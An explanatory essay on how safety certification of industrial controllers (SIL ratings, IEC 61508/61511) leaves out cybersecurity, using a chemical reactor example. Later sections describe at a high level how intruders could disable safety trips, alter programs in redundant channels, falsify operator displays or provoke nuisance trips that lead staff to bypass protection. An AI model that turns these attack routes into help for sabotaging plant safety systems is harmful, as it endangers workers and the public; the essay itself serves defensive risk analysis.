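# Safety-certified industrial equipment and the security weaknesses that certification leaves out

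## Safety functions, certificates and attackers in industrial automation

Industrial automation uses control systems to run machines and process plants with little human intervention. Many of these systems also protect people, for instance by stopping a press when a hand enters it or shutting down a reactor that overheats. Engineers call this functional safety, and manufacturers commonly pay an outside assessor to certify the equipment against international standards. The assessment deals mainly with breakdowns and human error and largely leaves out deliberate tampering.

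In March 2016, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues argued in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that a product can be approved under the safety standards and still have security dependencies that could cause an accident. A security dependency is a safety function's reliance on something an attacker could change, imitate or block, such as a sensor signal or the computer from which engineers program a controller.

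Hänninen and colleagues criticize the lack of coordination between safety and security engineering, not the work of the engineers in either field. The two fields have separate standards and processes, and often separate teams and authorities. The binding parts of the safety standards contain too few rules, and too little guidance, on how one discipline should take account of the other. The researchers acknowledge that some safety standards recommend attention to security, but all of them essentially cover only failures and some foreseeable misuse. They also think companies tend to aim for approval and stop once they have it.

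This claim is about what the rules permit, and it leaves open how many certified products have dangerous security dependencies and how often anyone exploits them. The researchers' own test was a single study of transport vehicles in a mine. But people who work with certificates every day hold a similar view. *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group called the 61508 Association, states flatly that nobody can consider a finished system safe without having considered its security.

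### A reactor that can overheat

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to the first edition of its main standard on the subject, illustrates the difference with an electric motor. A heat sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is an example of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input. Functional safety raises security concerns because an attacker may be able to reprogram the system that has to respond.

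A fuller example, a chemical reactor, extends a case in Ladkin's *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*. The reaction gives off heat. An ordinary controller regulates the feed of reactants, and if too much goes in, the temperature can climb to a dangerous level. The standards define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. The overheating is a hazard, but it has not yet caused harm, so engineers still have a chance to prevent it.

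In that interval, a second, separate system acts. Its temperature sensors send readings to a safety controller, which closes a valve on the feed and opens a vent when the temperature passes a fixed limit. The contents can then expand into a larger space, which lowers the pressure. A safety function is an automatic action like this one, which brings a process to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a given danger arises. The reactor is in its safe state when the feed is shut and the vent is open.

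A demand is an event in which the safety function is needed, in this case the temperature crossing the limit. Demands should be rare, and Ladkin supposes that experience has led the operators to expect no more than one a year. A fault in the safety function can therefore go unnoticed for months, so engineers test the function at intervals and estimate the chance that it will fail when needed. They express the result as a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable the function must be or has proved to be.

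The sensors, controller and valves that carry out safety functions in a process plant form a safety instrumented system (SIS). The controller that regulates the feed belongs to the process control system, which runs the plant from day to day and which the standards call the basic process control system (BPCS). According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), designers historically kept the SIS physically and logically separate from the plant's other systems, so that a failure of the ordinary controls could not disable the protection. Some modern designs let the two systems communicate or combine them in one device from one vendor, partly so that the process control system can receive information from the SIS.

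Engineers program the controllers from a computer called the engineering workstation. In a typical layout in NIST's guide, it shares a local network with the controller and the historian, a database of plant measurements. Much can depend on this computer, as one certified product shows. *Report to the Certificate Z10 16 06 20080 004* (Effenberger, 2019) describes SIMATIC S7 F/FH, a family of Siemens safety controllers for uses such as chemical processes. Engineers write and load the safety program with the same software they use for Siemens's ordinary controllers of that series, plus an add-on package that provides extra access protection. Safety messages to and from the controller travel over standard industrial networks, with an additional safety layer on top.

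If such a controller protected the reactor, the emergency shutdown would depend on the workstation, its software and everyone able to get past the access protection. The equipment may have all of these security dependencies even when it works exactly as its makers intended.

### Faults, mistakes and deliberate acts

In this field, safety means protection from faults and mistakes, and security means protection from deliberate acts. If the feed valve jams open or an operator types in the wrong feed rate, the reactor has a safety problem. If an intruder deliberately enters the same wrong rate, the heat and pressure are the same, but the reactor has a security problem as well. An intruder can also leave the feed alone and interfere with the shutdown, for example by suppressing the sensor readings that should trigger it.

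The usual defences against faults assume that faults are more or less accidental. The input and output modules of the Siemens family, for example, contain two channels that check each other. If the channels disagree and the diagnostics cannot tell which one is wrong, the output goes to the safe state. This is a good defence against a failing component, because two channels seldom go wrong in the same way at the same time. It does much less against someone who changes the instructions upstream, because both channels then receive the same wrong command and agree. According to NIST's guide, the redundancy in large remote-control systems may likewise not be enough against a malicious attack.

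Regulators have begun to treat safety and security together. *Cyber security*, a web page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), presents the protection of industrial control systems as part of the overall safety of plant and equipment at major-hazard sites. HSE's concerns include intrusion through corporate networks, maintenance work and software upgrades, as well as through the internet.

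### The main standards

Five standards, or series of standards, come up repeatedly:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and IEC (2010) intends it partly as a basis for standards in particular sectors.
- IEC 61511 applies that approach to safety instrumented systems in the process industries, so it is the one for the reactor; HSE (2017) uses it as the benchmark for such systems.
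- IEC 62061 covers the functional safety of control systems on machinery.
- ISO 13849 also covers machine control systems, but with performance levels from a to e in place of SILs.
- IEC 62443 is the series on the security of industrial automation and control systems, and it is not limited to functional safety.

### What a safety certificate covers

Safety certification is an assessor's statement that a product meets a functional safety standard within stated conditions of use. The IEC publishes the standards but does not certify products or offer a mark of approval. Outside firms, including the German TÜV companies, assess the products. The customer, usually the manufacturer, applies for the certificate and pays for the work, as TÜV Rheinland's *Testing and Certification Regulations* set out.

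The 61508 Association points out that anyone can issue a "certificate", in any form and with any scope, even if it covers only a few clauses of a standard. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, can check that an assessor is competent and impartial, but accreditation is not mandatory for functional safety. Accreditation also does not guarantee that a certificate is correct, because the audits are intermittent and look only at samples. The Association accepts that accredited certificates can contain mistakes, and it has seen good certificates without accreditation.

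An assessor may certify a component, such as a level sensor or a single controller, or a larger system. For the Siemens family, TÜV SÜD analysed how the hardware could fail, examined the software, simulated faults and tested the functions. It also checked resistance to heat, mechanical stress and electromagnetic interference, and reviewed the safety information in the manuals and quality management in manufacturing. Nearly all of this work concerns accidental failures.

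Other certificates cover a company's development process rather than a particular product. TÜV Rheinland's *Functional Safety Management* certificate for Phoenix Contact Electronics, a German manufacturer, is one example. Hackett (2026), in *Panasonic Industry obtains IEC 62443-4-1 certification for industrial automation & control systems*, reported a similar certificate in the security field, for the part of IEC 62443 that defines a secure product development process. Such a certificate is evidence about how a company works, but it does not show that anyone has tried to break into a given controller.

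The functional safety standards do not require certificates. IEC 61508 requires an independent functional safety assessment, and IEC 61511 requires that devices suit the application, be reliable enough and have supporting evidence. The demand for certificates comes from buyers. Risknowlogy, a consultancy, explains in *IEC 61511 Does NOT Require SIL-Certified Devices* that plant owners and engineering contractors seldom have the time or expertise to assess every device themselves, so they treat a third party's certificate as a practical shortcut. This is a sensible way to get reliability data, but it becomes risky when the buyer takes "certified" to mean "hard to tamper with". Buyers' reliance on certificates also gives some support to Hänninen and colleagues' remark that companies concentrate on the approval.

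### Conditions of use

IEC 61508 does require a safety manual. It contains what a system designer needs to use the product safely: how the device can fail and how often, how frequently to test it, the environment it tolerates, the permitted configurations and any interfaces that must not serve a safety purpose. The manual need not be a single document, and for the Siemens family the conditions are spread over eleven manuals and information sheets. The 61508 Association considers that a product with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with the standard. It also wants the manual to cover security, both the maker's measures and the tasks left to the system designer.

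TÜV SÜD's *EU-Type Examination Certificate* (2026) for the PNOZmulti 2, a safety controller made by the German firm Pilz, is valid only if the user meets the specifications in an accompanying report. The 23-page report lists the approved versions of each module. Its June 2026 revision, dated five weeks after the certificate, added a new version of one base module. Fixing a security flaw by changing the firmware also creates a new version, which the assessor must also deal with.

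A user who observes every condition still does not have a certified plant. A SIL applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the controller to the valve, and a component's certificate gives only the highest level that the component could support. In the Pilz report, one relay module qualifies for up to SIL 3 when wired through a redundant pair of outputs, but reaches only performance level c when wired through a single output. Intertek (2026), itself a certifier, warns customers that a functional safety certificate does not automatically make a product suitable for their safety function.

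The reactor's safety controller could have an excellent certificate even if the temperature sensor sits in a cool corner of the vessel, the feed valve sticks or the vent is too small. The controller's maker has no way of knowing about these problems. According to the 61508 Association, the maker knows the device's failure data, while the system's designer knows the process, the other equipment and the maintenance arrangements. The same division applies to security. Pilz or Siemens can build access protection into a controller, but neither can know who has the key to the room with the engineering workstation, or what else a plant has connected to its network.

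### Certification and the CE marking

Safety certification of this kind is voluntary, but machinery must carry the CE marking before it goes on the European market. By affixing the marking, a manufacturer declares that the product meets the European laws that apply to it. For some types of equipment, the legal procedure can include an examination by a notified body, an outside organisation designated under European law for the task.

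The same firm can do both jobs for the same product, which makes them easy to confuse. On 28 April 2026, TÜV SÜD issued type-examination certificates for the PNOZmulti 2 under the current Machinery Directive and under the Machinery Regulation that replaces it in January 2027. On the same day it issued another certificate, which allows Pilz to use TÜV SÜD's own mark and records that the testing was "on a voluntary basis". All the certificates refer to the same test report.

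The standards also differ in legal standing. Products that follow a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to meet the law. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, according to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by the Finnish consultancy Gofore. Omron's *Is Application Of IEC 61508 Compulsory Under Any EC Directive?* explains, with extracts from the IEC's guidance, that IEC 62061 was harmonised under the Machinery Directive. Manufacturers may still meet the law by means other than a harmonised standard.

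The PNOZmulti 2 certificates that list standards include IEC 61508, IEC 61511, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, but no part of IEC 62443. TÜV SÜD may still have looked at security, since a list of standards doesn't describe everything an examination covered. But a buyer cannot learn from the certificates how well the controller would withstand an attacker.

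## What a safety integrity level counts and what it leaves out

The Pilz report gives buyers one measure of dependability, the safety integrity level (SIL). *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes the SIL as a target probability of dangerous failure for one defined safety function.

Engineers can estimate the probability that a part will fail by counting how many have failed before. Nobody has a comparable count of people who try to disable a reactor's shutdown system, and the usual calculation does not include them.

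### What a SIL claim rests on

A company that claims a safety integrity level (SIL) must address random hardware failure, system architecture and design mistakes. Of these, only random hardware failure is routinely assigned a calculated probability.

For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, that probability is the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), the average chance that the function fails when needed. *Functional safety* (2015), a French paper on calculation methods, describes it as measuring safety integrity with respect to random hardware failures. Because a SIL applies to the whole function, Lundteigen and Rausand add up the probabilities for the sensors, the controller and the valves in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

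Each SIL covers a tenfold range of PFDavg values. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by PFDavg. Knowt's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a set of study notes, lists the range for each SIL.

| SIL | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

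A good PFDavg is not enough by itself. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from the safety-system maker Yokogawa, also lists hardware fault tolerance as something a designer must consider, meaning the number of dangerous faults that a part of the system can suffer and still do its job. A single sensor has a tolerance of 0, while a set of three sensors that needs only two to work has a tolerance of 1. This requirement makes it harder to reach a high SIL by relying on one component with an optimistic failure rate.

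Design mistakes need different treatment because software does not wear out and three copies of a faulty program will all produce the same error. The standard calls these systematic failures and addresses them by prescribing how developers should work. In *IEC TR 63069*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) explains that random failures have quantitative criteria, while for systematic failures a developer "only" has to assure a "systematic capability". Software for a SIL 3 function needs systematic capability 3, and the standard lists methods in what Ladkin calls "sheaves of tables".

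All this work hinders attackers somewhat. Careful development removes some of the mistakes they exploit, and redundant sensors may force them to falsify two readings instead of one. But the SIL doesn't measure either effect.

### One channel or three

This example uses the reactor's automatic shutdown, which engineers call a trip. A channel here means one temperature sensor and the electronics that process its signal. The example leaves out valve failures to keep the arithmetic short, and all of its numbers are illustrative.

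For a single channel, Lundteigen and Rausand give a simple approximation:

PFDavg ≈ λT/2

λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures, which disable the channel without anyone noticing. T is the proof-test interval, the time between the tests that reveal such failures. Suppose λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one hidden failure in 57 years, and technicians test the channel once a year, so T is 8,760 hours. The chance of a hidden failure in a given year is then about λT, or 1.8%.

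The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any time between tests, so a failed channel goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The result is about 8.8 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 band. Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret PFDavg as the average share of time that the function is down. For this reactor, that would mean about 77 hours a year of undetected trip failure.

With two-out-of-three voting, the reactor has three channels and shuts down when any two signal a trip. This keeps a single dead channel from preventing a shutdown and a single false alarm from causing one. The trip fails only if two channels are dead at the same time. The probability of that averages (λT)²/3 for each pair over the test interval, so the total for the three possible pairs is (λT)². This would be about 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, nearly thirty times lower than for a single channel.

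That figure is too optimistic, because it assumes that the channels always fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several redundant parts together, as when a technician miscalibrates all three sensors with the same faulty instrument. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe such failures by their root causes and their coupling factors, the features that make several parts vulnerable to the same cause. Here, the faulty instrument is the root cause, and its use on all three sensors is the coupling factor.

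The standard way to include this is to assume that a fraction β of the dangerous undetected failures have a common cause. The formula becomes:

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

The first term covers channels that fail separately, and the second treats common causes as one extra component whose failure disables the whole group. With β at 5%, separate failures contribute about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ and common causes about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The total of about 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ is in the SIL 3 band and corresponds to about 6 hours a year without protection.

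So even without an attacker, failures that affect the channels together account for about 60% of the total. In a similar example by Lundteigen and Rausand, with half the failure rate and a β of 10%, the share is 87%. The total therefore depends heavily on β. In a project for the petroleum industry, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues derived values for β from operational experience (*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, 2015).

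The formula is a simplification. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the standard's longer version, which also includes repair time and failures the equipment detects itself. If both are negligible, the longer version reduces to the one above.

A different convention for common-cause failures matters more here. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* (Lundteigen and Rausand) presents a Norwegian method that doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting, and *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) doubles it too. With that change, the reactor trip's probability of failure on demand is about 1.2 × 10⁻³, which puts it in the SIL 2 band even without an attack. The example is so close to the boundary that the choice of formula decides the band, and the attack figures below are no more exact than this calculation.

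### One altered program in all three channels

Like the paired channels in the Siemens modules, the three voting channels offer little protection against a change that reaches all of them. They normally run the same program, and anyone who can replace it can replace it in all three. If the new program ignores high temperatures, all three channels will give the same wrong output, and the vote won't detect the error. The safety controller in the 2017 Triton attack also had three processors.

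Reliability models can already include an event like this. When a single event, such as the loss of the power supply, can disable the whole function, Lundteigen and Rausand add its probability to the total as a separate item. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone makes a disabling change to the program, and that such a change goes unnoticed for half a year on average. Such changes then add 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻³ to the total, by the same reasoning as for a broken channel.

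The total is now about 5.7 × 10⁻³, so the trip is back in the SIL 2 band and is out of action for an average of 50 hours a year instead of 6. A single channel with the same attack risk would total 1.4 × 10⁻², in the SIL 1 band. The three-channel design is still better, but by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 12.

The 1% is an assumption and is not based on reactor data. The official calculation covers random hardware failures, so it would exclude the 1% and the function would still be rated SIL 3. Some methods include other kinds of failure. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), for example, has a separate entry for failures that a functional test does not reveal, and counts it towards a broader measure of safety unavailability. An altered program that behaves properly during the test could well be one of these failures.

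Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) reports that cybersecurity weaknesses can stop safety functions from working on demand but rarely appear in hazard studies or in risk assessments of safety instrumented systems.

### When the attacker also creates the danger

The calculation so far assumes that someone disables the trip and then leaves the reactor alone, so an accident still requires a demand, which occurs by chance.

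For random failures, the accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by PFDavg. If the ordinary controls let the reactor overheat once in ten years, the demand rate is 0.1 a year. Multiplying that by the PFDavg of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ gives about 7 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, or one in 14,000 years.

Multiplying is correct only if the demand and the failure of the trip are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely. Lundteigen and Rausand state this as a condition for using PFDavg at all, requiring the safety function to operate independently of the ordinary control system. Their example is a storage tank whose overfill protection has its own level sensor, controller and valve, so a control valve that opens by mistake does not cause the overfill protection to fail.

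An intruder who wants an accident has good reason to disable the trip and then make the reactor overheat. The demand then arrives while the protection is missing, so the accident rate is the rate of successful combined attacks, rather than the demand rate multiplied by the probability that the trip fails. One such attack every 1,000 years would mean 10⁻³ accidents a year, about 14 times as many as random failure causes.

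Replacing the trip with one that never failed unless attacked would only reduce the total from about 1.07 × 10⁻³ to 1.00 × 10⁻³ accidents a year. The rate of one combined attack in 1,000 years is again an assumption, but even at one in 14,000 years, attacks would cause as many accidents as the trip's other failures.

An attack could also raise the demand rate. In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, Ladkin supposes that malicious interference produces a high temperature every day instead of once a year. The reactor and its materials might then wear out sooner, and the safety analysis would no longer hold. PFDavg would also be the wrong measure, because it applies to rare demands.

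*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) examines the same problem in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a widely used method for deciding how much risk reduction a safety function must provide. Engineers list the layers of protection against a hazard and multiply their probabilities of failure. This assumes that the layers are independent. The paper accepts that assumption for physical failures, because the process control system and the safety instrumented system normally share no equipment. But a data link often connects the two systems, so an attacker who compromises one can use it to reach the other.

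In their case study of a reactor in a test facility at Qatar University, the probabilities they chose for the individual attack steps imply a chance of about 0.23% that both systems are compromised. Multiplying the separate chances for each system would give about 0.015%, so assuming the systems are independent understates the risk by a factor of about 16.

Even the larger figure may be too low. The model treats direct attacks on the two systems as independent, so once the link is gone or fully secure, the calculation goes back to simple multiplication. But an intruder who has already broken into one system to cause an accident is surely more likely than anyone else to try the other, even without a link between them.

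### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of an attack

Every figure for attacks in the reactor example is made up, and there is a serious argument that nobody could do much better.

The figure for λ, by contrast, can reasonably be estimated from past failures, because similar components in similar conditions fail at similar rates. Lundteigen and Rausand use the same failure rate as the reactor example and calculate that a single component would go through about 56 yearly tests before it failed one. No plant can wait that long, but an installation with 25 such components should see a failure about every second year, and a manufacturer with thousands in service will see many more.

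In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017), Jens Braband, who works on railway automation at Siemens, denies that security offers anything comparable. Braband argues that experience is a poor guide because the risk can change as soon as a new vulnerability becomes known. Targeted attacks are also deliberate and succeed because of design flaws, so both the attack and the weakness are systematic rather than random. In Braband's view, it "seems a fallacy" to quantify risk reduction in security the way safety engineers do.

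Ladkin draws a similar distinction in *The Notion of Security Risk*. If we know how often a running system enters a dangerous state by itself, we can work out a probability of harm. The chance of harm from a security vulnerability, however, depends on who knows about it, so a controller may become much more dangerous overnight without being changed.

Braband also makes the practical objection that subjective probabilities are hard to deal with in an approval process. A business can base an investment on somebody's best guess, but a railway's risk assessment has to satisfy a safety authority.

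This position is broadly consistent with existing practice. Safety engineers already handle most design mistakes by requiring good working methods rather than calculating a probability. If attacks are systematic, as Braband says, they belong with the design mistakes, and it is correct to leave them out of PFDavg. Something else must then cover them, and the obvious candidate is IEC 62443.

### Why security levels do not convert into SILs

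IEC 62443 has a scale of its own. A security level (SL) is a grade for the strength of attacker that a system or component should resist:

- SL 1 is for casual or accidental violations.
- SL 2 is for deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- SL 3 is for sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and motivation, by people who know industrial control systems.
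- SL 4 is for attackers with the same specialist skills but extended resources and high motivation.

The security scale resembles the SIL scale, so the two are easy to equate. Stanley, in *Functional Safety Meets Cybersecurity*, a presentation from TÜV Rheinland, shows them side by side and defines SIL 1 to SIL 4 as one dangerous failure in roughly 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, suspects that the security scale may have four levels simply because most safety standards do.

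A SIL describes how often a safety function may fail, whereas a security level describes a type of attacker. An owner who knows that a controller can resist a moderately equipped specialist still doesn't know how often one will attack. IEC 62443 also divides its requirements into seven groups, such as authentication, system integrity and data confidentiality, and each group can have its own level. A full security level is therefore a list of seven numbers, which no single SIL corresponds to. Separate levels make sense for safety equipment because integrity usually matters much more there than secrecy.

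In a 2015 draft of one part of IEC 62443, the committee nevertheless tried to calculate a security level (SL) from a risk score. Users rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied the ratings, divided the product by a "tolerable" risk of 4 and rounded the answer after a small correction. A likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 gave a score of 8 and SL 1, while two ratings of 3 gave a score of 9 and SL 2.

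Braband objects that the ratings only rank severity and likelihood. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings gives a number with no defined meaning. Similar scoring methods in reliability engineering can give the same score to scenarios whose real risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand. The draft also gave no reason for setting the tolerable risk at 4. Braband calls this approach dangerous "pseudo-quantification" because it lets users avoid thinking about security in substance. The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again.

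Braband recommends starting from the attacker. A 2015 German railway standard derives a security level from scores for a realistic attacker's resources and know-how. The level drops by one if, for example, the attacker would need access to the site. The railway operator and the safety authority decide which attackers the system must withstand. Analysts then use an ordinary risk matrix, without the multiplication, to check whether any scenario still looks unacceptable.

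This avoids false precision, but it still relies on judgements about likelihood. An operator who decides that a well-funded foreign team is not a "realistic" attacker has estimated a probability. That estimate is harder to see, and therefore harder to challenge, than a figure of one attack in 1,000 years.

Braband does allow one connection between the scales. Any system with a SIL should also meet SL 1, since safety engineers already have to consider operator error and foreseeable misuse. Railway safety standards directly cover more than half of the 41 requirements for SL 1, and railway safety systems usually meet about another quarter as good practice. Safety cases usually leave out the remaining quarter, which mostly concerns keeping the system available and tracing who did what. A SIL gives no guidance on the higher SLs, which all involve deliberate attackers. Braband still argued for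 keeping the two fields apart six years later, in *Safety vs. Security* (2023).

### Models that include attacks anyway

Tantawy and colleagues argue against leaving attacks out of the calculation, because doing so amounts to setting their probability to zero.

In their case study, the hazard is an overflow that could kill two or more people, and the target is no more than one such event in a million years. Conventional LOPA requires a risk reduction factor of 113 from the safety function. Including attacks on the process control system raises this to 117, even if the safety system is perfectly secure. If a direct attack on the safety system has a 0.3% chance of succeeding, and an intruder has a 4.3% chance of getting into it from a compromised control system, the required factor rises to 500.

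The new requirement of 500 is more than four times the original 113, yet both fall in the SIL 2 band. A buyer who specified only "SIL 2" would see no change. The example supports the researchers' claim that ignoring attacks can leave a plant short of its target, and it also shows that SIL bands can be too coarse to show the shortfall.

The probabilities are the weak point. Tantawy and colleagues based those for the process control system on their own penetration tests and a US database of vulnerabilities, but simply chose the 0.3% for the safety system as a reasonable value. They acknowledge that such figures are debatable, that no agreed data exist and that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of attacks from around the world. An error of just 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a direct attack changes the required factor by about 15% when the chance is low, and by about 80% when it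 is close to the point where no design can meet the target.

*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) separates the size of a risk from confidence in the estimate. An analysis that ignores an intelligent adversary may greatly underestimate the risk, while one that includes the adversary may be closer on average but too uncertain to support a decision. According to the paper, most technical methods address only the size of the risk. This criticism applies to Cyber LOPA, which produces a single required factor from inputs that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

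Other researchers try to connect the fields without an attack rate. Kosmowski (2019) proposes determining and verifying the SIL as usual, then validating it depending on the security level of the system. In principle, poor security could then count against a SIL claim. But somebody still has to decide how much a given security level should count, and this comes close to the conversion that Braband rejects. In *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments*, a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, Malm, Berger and colleagues see a need for cooperation, especially in identifying risks and deciding what to do about them. Neither task requires a common scale.

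Braband's criticism is convincing against presenting an attack probability as a measurement, but less so against using one to find out what a safety claim depends on. The reactor's trip stays in the SIL 3 band only if changes that disable it and go unnoticed for half a year happen less than about once in 1,750 years. Even without knowing the true rate, an owner can see that no experience could support such a figure. In the Qatar case study, once the chance of a successful direct attack exceeds about 0.7%, no safety system can meet the target, however reliable its hardware.

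If someone compared the loaded program with an approved copy every week, in a way the intruder could not falsify, a change would go unnoticed for three or four days on average. By the same arithmetic, the trip would then stay in the SIL 3 band even with a 2% chance of such a change each year. This check would work against an intruder who disables the trip and waits, but not against one who makes the reactor overheat the same afternoon.

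## How a security weakness becomes a physical hazard

An altered program or a false sensor reading injures people only if something in the plant overheats, bursts or moves while the protections against it are missing or too slow. In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, Ladkin writes that an intrusion can lead to harm by creating a hazard, making a hazard more frequent, or stopping a safety function from working properly. On the reactor, these effects look different from the control room and leave different protections in place. Harm can also come more slowly, when repeated false shutdowns lead the plant's own staff to switch the protection off.

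### Creating the hazard

An intruder can create the hazard by using the process control system to raise the feed rate. An operator with accurate displays would see the high feed rate and the rising temperature, and could cut the feed by hand. But the displays may depend on the system the intruder controls. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on a simulated chemical plant, assumes that an intruder can corrupt both sensor data and operator displays. The operator may then see a normal temperature while the actual temperature rises.

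If the safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, controller and valve, it should still act, and the attack ends in an unplanned shutdown. A mechanical relief valve, which opens under pressure without software, may also protect the equipment.

However, the SIS can fail to prevent the accident even when nobody has tampered with it. If it shares a temperature sensor with the process control system, one false reading can give both the wrong temperature. The SIS may also have too little time to respond. In *Risk assessment of machinery system with respect to safety and cyber-security*, Malm, Ahonen and Välisalo (2018) discuss the assumption that an intact safety system can handle whatever a compromised machine control system does. They think this may be true when the machine is not very quick and the safety system has enough time to respond.

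A reactor's designers choose a temperature limit that leaves time to act after a plausible fault, but an intruder who can change several controls at once may make the temperature rise faster than any single fault would. The intruder may also create a hazard that the plant has no safety function for, because the analysts thought the necessary combination of faults was too unlikely to need one.

### Making demands more frequent

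In Ladkin's example of daily high temperatures, the trip works each time. The operators see real alarms and shutdowns, and would probably look for a sticking valve or badly tuned controller before suspecting an intruder.

All the protections remain in place, but the trip now has to work every day. With daily demands, an accident follows soon after the trip fails, so the accident rate is roughly the rate at which the whole trip fails. Multiplying 365 demands a year by the three-channel trip's PFDavg of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ gives an accident about every four years, which is far too pessimistic because a trip that works on Monday will almost certainly work on Tuesday.

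In the three-channel example, common causes disable the trip about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ times a year. Separate failures of two channels between yearly tests add about 8.3 × 10⁻⁴. Together they lead to about one accident every 590 years, compared with one every 14,000 years when a demand came once a decade. The calculation leaves out the valves, which may wear out faster if they have to close every day.

Plant staff can interrupt this sequence by counting demands on the safety system. Malm and colleagues list monitoring the demand rate as one of the tasks of running such a system. If the analysis allows for one high-temperature demand a year, a second within a month deserves an investigation, even if the trip worked both times.

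### Stopping the safety function

According to Ladkin, an intruder could suppress the sensor inputs or change the safety function so that it takes only some of the necessary actions. An altered trip might close the feed but leave the vent shut. The operator would usually notice nothing, because a disabled trip looks the same as a working one while the temperature is normal. A test that checked only the feed valve would not reveal the change either.

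The ordinary controls still keep the temperature down, and if they fail, the plant may have its alarms, a manual shutdown and the relief valve. An intruder who wants to cause an accident must therefore also defeat these protections or wait for them to fail.

Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a security company's early analysis of the Triton attack, explains why it is difficult to cause physical damage by breaching a safety instrumented system. A breach does not endanger anyone as long as the system still performs its safety function or fails safe. To cause damage, the intruder must know where losing the safety function would let the process run out of control, with no mechanical device to stop it. Dragos thought an intruder was unlikely to learn all this through network espionage alone.

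That is a reasonable argument against expecting frequent attacks of this kind, but it depends on few people having both intrusion skills and knowledge of a particular plant. It applies less to insiders, who may already know the process, and it will become weaker in general if such expertise becomes easier to acquire.

### False shutdowns and bypasses

Dragos considered a plant shutdown the most likely result of interference with an SIS, and the easiest to cause. An intruder can make the system trip without cause or leave a visible change that makes staff doubt the system. In a false trip, the operator sees the reactor shut down at a normal temperature. Production then stops or slows while engineers look for the reason.

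A false shutdown can be hazardous even though it puts the reactor in its safe state. Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*, analysed a radio protocol for industrial sensors and rated attacks that only jam or flood the link as having no safety impact, because the equipment goes to a safe state. That rating is fair for a single shutdown of a machine that is safe when stopped. Even then there can be exceptions, and according to a note in IEC 61508, analysts should consider whether a spurious safety action could create a new hazard. The rating also doesn't account for how people may respond to repeated false shutdowns.

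PROFIsafe is a widely used protocol for safety messages. The *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), from PROFIBUS & PROFINET International (PI), the organisation behind the protocol, warns that nuisance trips may tempt production staff to manipulate safety functions or even remove them. PI is discussing electrical noise and poor cabling, not attacks, and it gives no accident as an example. But staff who are tired of nuisance trips will feel the same temptation whatever causes them, including an attack.

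Causing such trips does not necessarily require access to the safety program either. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe Environment* (2015) warns that ordinary traffic, such as constant updates for operator displays, can overload a network until safety messages time out. An intruder who could only slow the network might therefore still cause a safety function to be bypassed.

After a bypass, the reactor has the same protection as if the intruder had disabled the trip directly, except that the operators know about it, though the next shift may not. The best time to stop this sequence is when staff decide whether to bypass the trip. IEC 61511 requires access protection for the bypass function and calls for bypasses to be installed so that alarms and manual shutdown still work. If staff force an input or output to a chosen value while the SIS stays in service, they need procedures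 and access security, and the change must be announced or set off an alarm. A plant can also put a time limit on every bypass and treat unexplained trips as possible attacks.

A team that relies on security guidance alone could miss this route. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification on security threats to machine safety functions, focuses on intentional malicious actions and expressly excludes physical bypasses.

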